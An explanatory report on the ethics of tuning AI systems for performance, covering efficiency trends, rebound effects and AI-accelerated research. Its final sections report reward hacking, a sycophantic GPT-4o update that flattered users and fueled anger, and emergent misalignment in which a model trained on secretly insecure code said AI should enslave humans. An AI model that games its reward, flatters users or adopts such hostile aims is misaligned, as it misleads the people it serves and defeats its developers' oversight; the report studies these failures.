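# The Ethics of Improving AI Performance Under Uncertainty About the Consequences

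## What performance optimization is and why its ethics are disputed

Performance optimization is the engineering work of raising an AI system's test scores, speeding up its answers or lowering its computing costs. Most of it is routine work in which engineers improve an existing kind of system by a few percent. This work goes on at suppliers of hospital software, at social media companies and in the handful of laboratories that train the most powerful models, and it looks much the same from day to day in all of them.

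The ethics of performance optimization are disputed because people disagree about what its small gains might add up to. Some people, many of them inside AI laboratories, think that AI is improving faster than anyone can learn to control it, and that this could cause harm on a very large scale. If they are right, an engineer who makes training 1% cheaper has brought that harm slightly closer. Others see the same change as a saving on chips and electricity, with no more moral significance than speeding up a database.

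In this report, capability means what a model can do across tasks, as distinct from what it tends to do. For example, a model may be able to write malicious code but still refuse nearly every request for it. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation developers need to reach a given level of capability.

### Building and serving a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers ("weights"). Given some text, it computes a probability for every word or word fragment ("token") that could come next. Engineers tune something at each of the six stages of development that *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) identifies: data collection, pretraining, post-training, integration into a product, deployment, and updates after release.

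The raw material for pretraining is text from across the internet, much of it worthless or repeated, so developers filter it. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists language identification, length filters and the removal of duplicates as the coarse first pass. It also argues that the choice of pretraining data sets the upper limit of a model's capabilities and how efficiently the model acquires them. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published a detailed account in *Olmo 3* of every stage of building a family of models at the Allen Institute for AI. They drew a training mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion and repeated the better documents more often. They first compared candidate mixes by training small models, which takes less compute. Small models score no better than chance on hard mathematics and coding tests, so the team measured how much probability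 each one gave to the correct answers.

In pretraining, the network predicts the next token at each point in the text, and an algorithm nudges the weights so that the token that really follows becomes more probable. Pretraining loss is the measure of how badly the model predicts. For a text of N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

that is, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that did come next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes the other methods of modern AI as mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes out of this one process.

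An engineer can work here on the optimizer (the rule that turns prediction errors into weight changes), the learning rate (the size of each change), the order of the data and the speed of the code. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical set of choices for a small model: a recent optimizer, Muon, and a second phase of pretraining with a larger share of code, mathematics and reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues gave their larger model twice the peak learning rate of the smaller one, which they admit is unintuitive, and partly compensated by processing more text at each step. They also used custom kernels, small programs that each carry out a single operation on a chip. With these and other measures, the larger model's training run used about 41% of its chips' theoretical arithmetic capacity, which leaves considerable room for improvement.

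Training the larger Olmo model took roughly 56 days on 1,024 processors, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Cutting that time by 1% would save about half a day and $27,500. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and 1% of that is millions. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its coding agent AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication, which made that kernel 23% faster and cut the training time of the company's Gemini model by 1%.

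A developer can use such a saving to reduce computation or to get more out of the same amount. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the second option through "effective compute", the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency gain. If a team needs only 99% of the old computation but still uses all of it, the effect is the same as having 1/0.99, or about 1.01, times as much. Many such gains multiply together, and estimates of the total are several-fold a year, with very large error bars.

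Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and post-training turns that model into an assistant. In post-training, developers fine-tune the model on example answers and then apply reinforcement learning (RL). During RL, the model produces answers, which a person, another model or an automatic checker scores, and the algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not measure the effects of post-training, although RL is where a model learns to solve science problems, write code and behave honestly.

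Tuning at this stage starts with data again. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model, describes how the developers first used fixed rules to remove endless repetition, harmful content and personal information. They then used specialized models to find samples that mixed languages unnaturally, and finally removed anything that overlapped with test questions, which left 871,000 examples. The survey of data optimization cites a much more selective framework, which reached leading results in reasoning with 12% of the training data. Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates for fine-tuning, each on 256 processors for 36 hours, and made their RL training four times faster. Speeding up RL produces much the same model sooner, or a stronger one for the same money, while changing what earns a reward tends to change how the model acts.

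Engineers call running a finished model "inference", and every answer takes computation. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory for the weights to about a quarter, but usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. Better kernels also help, and *Kernel-Smith* (2026) attributes large gains to careful kernel work in vLLM and SGLang, two open-source packages for serving models.

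AI systems now do part of this tuning. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes an AI agent at Meta that writes kernels for recommendation models, including those behind the company's advertising. The kernels run 1.2 to 17 times as fast as a standard baseline, and the agent writes them in hours instead of weeks. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, developers increasingly use AI systems to build the next version of those systems. So the engineer whose conduct is in question may be someone who started an agent and approved its output.

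### Four cases

Four invented cases give an idea of how varied the work is.

In Case A, a hospital software firm sells a model that schedules staff and operating rooms. An engineer there makes the model 30% cheaper to run, so the firm can offer it to hospitals that could not afford it before.

In Case B, an engineer at a frontier lab, one of the few companies that train the most capable models, finds a change that saves 1% of pretraining compute. Her managers will decide whether to use less compute or train a slightly stronger model.

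In Case C, a product team tunes an assistant on users' ratings of its answers, and the ratings go up. The team has no separate measure of whether the answers have become more accurate.

In Case D, a volunteer writes faster serving code for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and releases it for free. Students and small clinics will use it, and people the volunteer would never choose to help may use it too.

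### Three questions inside "moral weight"

Whether the work in these cases carries moral weight is really three questions, and people who disagree about it are often answering different ones.

The question of effects is whether the act changes anything in the long run. This is a factual question about the act's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. If a colleague in case B would have found the same change a month later, the engineer's counterfactual effect is closer to one month of the saving than to all of it.

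Another question is whether those effects count for or against the act. Even large effects may not give a person a usable reason, since the person may have no way to tell whether they will be good or bad. And a reason against an act does not by itself show that the act is wrong. In case A, the engineer should also consider the hospitals and anyone else who would be worse off if the work stopped.

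The question of blame concerns what the person knew, what she could have found out, and what else she could have done. Its answer can differ from the answers to the other two questions. If an engineer's harmless-looking change contributes to a disaster that nobody could have foreseen, she has done nothing blameworthy, even though the effect is terrible. An engineer who ships a change for the bonus, believing it will probably hurt people, is open to blame even if, by luck, nobody is harmed.

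Ignorance is the usual excuse, and it is more convincing in some of the four cases than in others. Staff at the hospital firm may never have heard the argument that cheaper AI adds to a larger danger. The engineer in case B can hardly claim the same. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond human understanding or control. Still, she may have heard the warning and have honest reasons to doubt it.

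### Risk, uncertainty and unawareness

How much a person can know about consequences also varies. A decision-maker faces risk when she knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. For example, a team that has run a quantized model on ten thousand past requests knows fairly well how often it will fail on similar ones. A decision-maker faces uncertainty when she can list the outcomes but has no well-founded probabilities for them, and unawareness when the list is incomplete because there are outcomes no one has thought of.

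The standard tool for weighing consequences is expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. It works smoothly only under risk. Suppose a change brings a certain benefit of 1 unit and, with probability p, a harm of 1,000 units. Its expected value is 1 − 1,000p. If p is one in 100,000, the expected value is 0.99 and the change looks well worth making. If p is one in 100, it is −9. Someone whose credence (degree of belief) covers that whole range can't use the formula to decide whether to make the change. The problem is worse under unawareness, because the sum has no term for an outcome nobody has thought of.

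Tuning involves all three. An engineer can usually measure how a change affects cost and error rates, but its effect on the future course of AI is much harder to predict. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. An engineer deciding whether to hold back a change faces a similar dilemma, with far less information and power.

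In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, the forum writer Davidmanheim (2026) quotes an unusually frank example of unawareness from Pachocki, one of the field's leaders. Pachocki predicts that further transformative capabilities will appear once pretraining loss falls into a certain range. He does not know what they will be, and adds that "we may not be testing for them today". Unforeseen outcomes may be good, so unawareness alone gives no reason to stop, but it does undermine confidence that someone has already counted everything that matters.

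### Ordinary work or a dangerous race

Many engineers think these concerns are out of proportion to the job. Engineers in any field make things cheaper and faster, and doing so in AI has clear benefits. Google DeepMind's 1% gain saved expensive computation, as the company said. General-purpose AI already has useful applications in healthcare, scientific research and education. Bengio and colleagues estimated early in 2026 that adoption was probably still below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, where a lower price could matter a great deal. On this view, engineers have the duties of any competent professional: to test the change, report the results honestly, protect people's data, and refuse work that will foreseeably injure someone. The pace of the whole field is the responsibility of those who set budgets and write laws. These engineers argue that anyone who tried to weigh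 the fate of civilization at every code change would do the job badly and would probably misjudge the consequences as well.

The opposing intuition judges a single improvement by its part in the progress of the whole field. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call slowing fundamental capability advances "extremely necessary and urgent". Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI and signed the July statement, wrote beside it that the world is "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", meaning a point at which AI systems improve their successors in a runaway process. If the speed of progress is the danger, and that speed comes largely from thousands of modest improvements, then the people who make them contribute to the danger even if they mean well. William Saunders,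 a former OpenAI researcher, recalled imagining himself as a nuclear physicist in the 1940s, and thought he might well have joined the Manhattan Project to keep Hitler from threatening the world with a nuclear weapon.

The July statement supports this second intuition less than it may seem to. It asks the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for pacing, and it says that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It does not ask any engineer to stop work, and its signatories were still employed at the companies. Someone who regards tuning as ordinary work could consistently sign it, reasoning that a collective problem needs a collective remedy. A critic who thinks tuning contributes to the race could reply that anyone who calls the race deadly should explain why they are still taking part.

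Neither intuition fits all four cases well. Nearly everyone at first sees case A as ordinary work, and case B is the one that people worried about a race have in mind. In case C, the team may have changed only how its assistant tends to answer, without making it more capable, so a focus on speed misses what could go wrong. The volunteer in case D is not racing anybody, but the new code makes these models cheaper to run for everyone who has a copy.

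## How performance gains add up to more capable and more widespread AI

A lab that finds a way to train models with less compute can use the freed chips to train a stronger model or to run experiments, some of which lead to further savings. If the method becomes public, developers with smaller budgets can reach a level of capability that they could not afford before. How much these effects matter depends on how fast efficiency improves overall, and on whether a particular piece of tuning contributes to that improvement at all.

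### Stronger models and wider access

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) sets out a simple model of who benefits when training gets cheaper. The model starts from the performance a developer gets per dollar of training compute. Better chips raise it by carrying out more operations per dollar, and better algorithms raise it by needing fewer operations. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The compute to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price.

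Each time costs fall, more developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and every developer gets a better model for the money it already spends (the performance effect).

A hypothetical example shows how the two work together. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion on a training run, a mid-sized company spends $10 million and a university group spends $100,000. The lab's model is the first with some new ability, such as finding security holes in software. If the cost of training a model with that ability falls sixfold a year, the company can train one after about two and a half years and the university group after about five. If the cost falls threefold a year, they wait a little over four years and a little over eight. Meanwhile the lab, still spending $1 billion, has trained a stronger model. This is why Pilz and colleagues expect the biggest spenders to discover new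 capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and to stay ahead even as older capabilities spread.

The performance and access effects also carry different risks. The performance effect produces abilities nobody has seen before, but only a few developers have them at first, and those developers can test for them. The access effect spreads known abilities to so many developers that oversight becomes difficult. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leaders could use their stronger models for defense, such as detecting cyberattacks. They add that this may fail where attack is easier than defense. For instance, even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

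In the model, spending stays constant, everyone gets each efficiency gain at the same time, and developers use only models they have trained themselves. In reality, leading labs have greatly increased their spending, which extends their lead. Access can also spread faster than in the model, because people who use open-weight models don't have to pay to train them. The volunteer in case D widens access by making existing models cheaper to run.

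### Rebound

Total computation can rise even when each use takes less computation, because people may use a model more when it becomes cheaper. Economists call this response a rebound effect. In case A, suppose each run of the scheduling model takes 30% less computation and so costs 30% less. Total computation falls only if the number of runs rises by less than about 43% (1/0.7 − 1). If new customers double the number of runs, the total rises to 1.4 times its previous level.

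How a saving in computation per use affects total computation depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly use responds to price. If use is proportional to price^(−ε), and price is proportional to the computation per use, c, then total computation is proportional to c^(1−ε). Reducing c therefore increases total computation whenever ε is greater than 1.

Nobody has a good estimate of ε for frontier AI, but the growth in spending gives a hint. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 his data covered. Customers have clearly not kept all the savings. Some of that growth came from better models, though, and the totals don't separate it from the response to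 lower prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also notes that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models, so users who want the best results may spend more even while last year's performance gets cheaper.

Rebound matters for the long run because, as Todd points out, more revenue means more money for compute. Cheaper serving can therefore help pay for the next training run, so an engineer at a frontier lab who works only on serving costs may still contribute to stronger models.

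### How fast efficiency improves

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute a newer model needs to match an older one. The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. As *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) summarizes it, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about three each year. That estimate is now historical, because its data run from 2012 to 2023 and mostly concern pretraining.

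A newer estimate had to get around a problem with benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. A hard benchmark gives every weak model a score near zero, an easy one gives every strong model a score near 100%, and most become too easy within a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

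score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b describes how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 that equals one half when capability and difficulty match. On this scale, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and an α_b of 1, the formula predicts a score of 50% for GPT-5 and about 26% for GPT-4. The best models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

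Part of that rise came from larger training runs. The researchers combined the scores with estimates of training compute to separate the effect of extra compute from that of better software. Epoch AI, the research group where several of them work, puts the result at about six times less training compute each year for the same capability.

The sixfold figure includes gains from post-training that the threefold figure largely left out, because benchmark scores reflect post-training as well as pretraining. The difference between the two therefore does not show that progress has doubled. The sixfold figure also assumes that a single number can measure capability, which is only roughly true. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that included images. Developers can also tune models to do well on benchmarks without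 improving them much elsewhere.

The highest estimates, 16 to 60 times a year, are for "catch-up" progress, meaning the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability level that another model has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each capability level, its author fitted a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any before them. The median of these lines gives 16 times a year, while an average with subjective weights gives 60. The estimate is imprecise, since it nearly quadruples with the method of averaging. The author's guess for the following year was 20 times, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

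Developers who follow can also do things that leaders can't, such as distilling a stronger model or copying a method that has already worked. A catch-up rate is therefore more relevant to the access effect, while the sixfold rate, which comes from frontier models, is more relevant to the performance effect. A lab can't use either rate to determine how much better next year's best model will be.

### Large ideas and routine work

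If every gain saved 1%, a sixfold improvement would take about 178 of them. Real gains vary in size, and it matters morally whether the total comes mainly from a few large ideas or from a lot of routine work. Pilz and colleagues note that algorithmic improvements usually come in separate jumps. One such jump in image classification was residual connections, which let signals skip layers of a network.

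An experiment on language models suggests a larger role for routine work. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public model recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained many combinations of them, such as a 2025 recipe on 2019 data. At a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of gain were mostly independent.

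The data improved largely through the kind of work many engineers do every day. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Newer collections draw on scrapes of the whole internet and use trained classifiers to predict which documents will help a model. No single filter accounts for the improvement, although building the classifiers took more work than adjusting a setting.

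There are good reasons not to apply the gains of 12.0 and 3.7 times directly to frontier models, since the experiment used less than a millionth of the compute that went into GPT-4, only public methods, and ten fairly easy benchmarks. If the two gains multiply, they come to about 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times a year, well below even the threefold estimate. Patel and Han also warn against concluding that work on model design mattered little. They think it mainly helped by keeping long training runs from breaking down or running out of memory, which made much larger amounts of compute usable.

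In frontier models, better methods can more than make up for a smaller training run. OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute, which Epoch AI attributes to the company's efforts to scale up post-training.

Compute still limited what OpenAI could do. According to Epoch AI, post-training a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time or too much compute for experiments. When experiments limit progress, an engineer who reduces the compute they need may do more for future models than one who saves the same amount on a single large training run.

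### The published loss curves

Until November 2026, the public had little direct evidence about pretraining at the leading labs. That month, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code held out for testing. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then roughly seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. If the loss is measured using natural logarithms, the probability that a typical OpenAI model gives to the correct token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

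"Seven times as fast" is less dramatic than it sounds because the earlier period was unusually slow. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

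One explanation for the sudden change is that OpenAI used a backlog of improvements all at once. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of ordinary human research together with spare compute. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. Efficiency gains that developers have found but not yet used are called algorithmic overhang, and on this account the loss fell steeply because OpenAIed used its overhang. If so, the loss is unlikely to keep falling at the new rate. gw isn't certain that this is what happened, but considers it the default explanation.

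Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so a new tokenizer can raise a model's loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well. The change could hide some progress in the earlier period, but it is unlikely to explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI made another such change around then.

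Kaplan points out that even a perfect measurement of loss would miss the effects of post-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. This is one objection to proposals to cap pretraining loss. An engineer who improves reinforcement learning can therefore advance the frontier without changing OpenAI's published curve.

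### AI that speeds up AI research

Tuning can also speed up later improvements. If engineers make a coding agent faster or more reliable, its users can test more ideas, and some of those ideas will improve the next agent. The parts of research that AI does not speed up limit this effect. Suppose coding takes half of a team's time and AI makes coding ten times faster. The whole project then goes only about 1.8 times as fast, because the rest of the work takes as long as before.

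The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR researchers spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 reviewing data on released and unreleased models, compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they estimated Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, the models would still be improving at about 1.2 times their previous pace without AI assistance.

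The doubling is highly uncertain. METR's estimates of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from other labs. Most of the tasks had clear answers, so the result may not carry over to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

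Others accept that Anthropic's progress sped up but question the cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) points out that OpenAI's progress sped up similarly in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Since then, the best scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index have risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up at that time, but it did by about the same factor in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the benefits of large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

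METR partly agrees, since its researchers thought that factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic has also said, in a passage quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, that the gains it could identify behind one large advance, in its model Claude Mythos Preview, were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance", and that it interviewed the people involved to make sure. AI could still have played a large role by October 2026, when better models were available, but this evidence makes it hard to believe that AI has simply been improving itself since 2025.

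Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasizes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration: progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. Even if the real speedup is closer to 1.4 times, tuning the tools that AI researchers use also speeds up AI research, which most other tuning does not.

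### Which tuning reaches the frontier

An improvement is most likely to matter for frontier capability if it works on very large models and a frontier lab can use it. Much everyday tuning meets neither condition.

Some gains grow with scale and others shrink. Suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to C^(−b), where C is training compute and b is a small constant. Some changes are equivalent to the same percentage increase in compute, such as 1%, at any scale. But a change that raises b from 0.050 to 0.055, and makes no difference at some small scale C₀, is equivalent to multiplying compute by (C/C₀)^0.1 at a larger scale. When C is a million times C₀, that factor is about 4, so an engineer who rejected the change after testing it only on small models would miss a fourfold gain.

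Data filtering, by contrast, may help small models more than large ones. Patel and Han think small models benefit a lot from carefully chosen text because they have little capacity. A large model can absorb more lower-quality text, and if its developers filter too strictly, it has to train on the same documents dozens of times, which gives worse results. Engineers should therefore be careful about claiming, or worrying, that a gain on a small test model will carry over to frontier models. The engineer in case B has less reason to doubt that her change affects frontier models, because it saves compute in a frontier lab's own pretraining.

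It also matters who gets to use an improvement. A method that a lab keeps secret strengthens that lab's models but doesn't lower costs for anyone else. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's report were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks some of its advantages are worth protecting. But Larsen and colleagues warn that algorithmic progress a company has discovered but not used can leak or be stolen, which would speed up other developers. Publishing a method makes its spread certain, and frontier labs can adopt it too.

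Work on serving is hard to separate from work on training because reinforcement learning requires huge amounts of inference. Patel and Han say that labs train some frontier models on up to 100 times as much data as would be compute-optimal for training models of that size. They do this to reduce the cost of running the models, both for customers and during reinforcement learning. Faster serving code could therefore help to train stronger models as well as widen access. In case D, this depends on whether the volunteer's code is better than what the labs already have.

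The engineer at the hospital firm in case A, by contrast, is improving a scheduling model that no frontier lab will use, and the savings go to hospitals. Some of the money may reach a cloud provider, and if the product relied on a frontier lab's model, the lab would earn a little extra revenue, but the effect on frontier capability would be close to zero.

Many narrow systems also reach what Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling, where a better model is no longer more useful. Their example is a voice-controlled application with a fixed set of commands, which gains nothing from better accuracy on rare words because users never need to say them. Classifiers for handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and making one faster today saves some electricity.

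A narrow model can still be dangerous. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much compute to train as GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar biological design tools could help someone develop a bioweapon. An engineer who makes such a tool cheaper or more accurate may increase that risk without advancing general AI capability.

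## How tuning for a score changes what a system does

Tuning that never reaches the frontier can still cause harm by changing how a system behaves. Engineers train a model on something they can count, like clicks, ratings or passed tests, because they can't train it directly on what people want from it, such as sound advice or a fair picture of the news. This stand-in, or proxy, usually works well at first, because answers that people rate highly tend to be better. But training reinforces any behavior that raises the score, including some that does nothing for users or leaves them worse off.

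### When the score and the goal come apart

Suppose the team in case C tunes its assistant on user ratings in five rounds. Users give higher ratings to answers that are useful (U) and to answers that flatter them (F), so the average rating is U + F. But flattery makes people more confident in their bad ideas, so the assistant's true value to them is U − F. The easy gains in usefulness soon run out, while the assistant keeps getting better at flattery.

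| Round | Usefulness (U) | Flattery (F) | Rating (U + F) | True value (U − F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 11 | 7 |
| 3 | 12 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 4 | 13 | 7 | 20 | 6 |
| 5 | 13 | 11 | 24 | 2 |

The rating rises in every round, but the true value peaks at 8 in the third round and then falls to 2, most of the way back to where it started. In general, the rating rises as long as U + F grows, and the true value falls whenever F grows faster than U. The team sees only the rating, so it has no reason to stop after the third round. The engineer who added 4 points to the rating in the fifth round will get about as much credit as the engineer who added 5 in the second.

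If flattery did no harm, the true value would equal U and level off at 13, and the last round would only waste effort. The damage a bad proxy does therefore depends on what else it rewards and how hard the team optimizes for it.

Reward hacking is a more blatant failure, in which a system scores well without doing what its developers wanted to measure. In an old example described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an AI system playing a boat-racing game learned to hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats such behavior as a natural consequence of modern training.

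### Ratings and clicks

Something very like case C happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update made several changes, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

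A small change in the weight of one signal can reverse what a model learns. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main signal and 3 points higher on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If the main signal has a weight of 1 and the ratings have a weight of 0.30, flattery loses 1 point and gains 0.9, so the model learns to be frank. Raising the ratings' weight to 0.35 increases the gain to 1.05, so the model learns to flatter.

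OpenAI's standard tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, began to withdraw it within days, and later called the launch the wrong decision. This is OpenAI's own account. The company calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures for how much more sycophantic the model became or how many people it harmed.

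Social media companies have been tuning for clicks for much longer. In 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting which ones a user would reply to, share or linger on. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited this algorithm with 806 American users. For each person, they collected the ten posts the algorithm would have shown first and the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed, then mixed the two sets and asked the person about each post.

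Compared with the most recent posts, the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents (0.24), and they made readers feel worse about those opponents (0.17). Users liked the algorithm's choices very slightly better overall (0.06). But they liked its political choices less (0.18), even though Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Engagement was a passable measure of which posts people wanted to see in general, but a poor measure of which political posts they wanted to see.

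*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar gap. The study compared the feeds of 715 American users in 2024 with the values those users said they held. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values that the algorithm amplified had a correlation of −0.15. One likely reason, which the researchers have not yet tested directly, is that people often reply to posts to argue with them, and the algorithm can weigh a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats, and in a replication it disappeared for Republicans.

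It is less clear whether such feeds have a lasting effect on people's politics. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram found that ranking had no significant effect on polarization over periods of up to three months, but Milli and colleagues point out that those experiments could not capture how ranking changes what people choose to write.

### Habits that spread

Training for one situation can change a model's behavior in others. In one harmless example, OpenAI's models started filling their metaphors with goblins and gremlins in late 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced the habit to a reward for "Nerdy", an optional playful style. The reward tended to give Nerdy responses higher scores when they mentioned such creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so the average Nerdy response contained nearly 80 times as many as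 the average response without it.

The reward applied only to the Nerdy style, but during training, mentions of goblins increased at nearly the same relative rate in responses without that style. OpenAI also used some of the model's outputs in later training, which probably reinforced the pattern. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, but the next model, GPT-5.5, had started training before anyone found the cause, and goblins appeared even more often in its outputs.

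Harmful behavior can also spread from the trained task to unrelated ones. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security hole. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But it also gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a chosen set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave no such answers to these questions. The researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

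Two of the team's control experiments help explain this. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, so fine-tuning alone wasn't the cause. Models trained on the same insecure code also did not become misaligned in this way when the users in the training examples had asked for it, perhaps for a class. The team hypothesizes that the model learns the apparent intent behind the answers, and that an assistant that secretly sabotages its users' code looks malicious in general.

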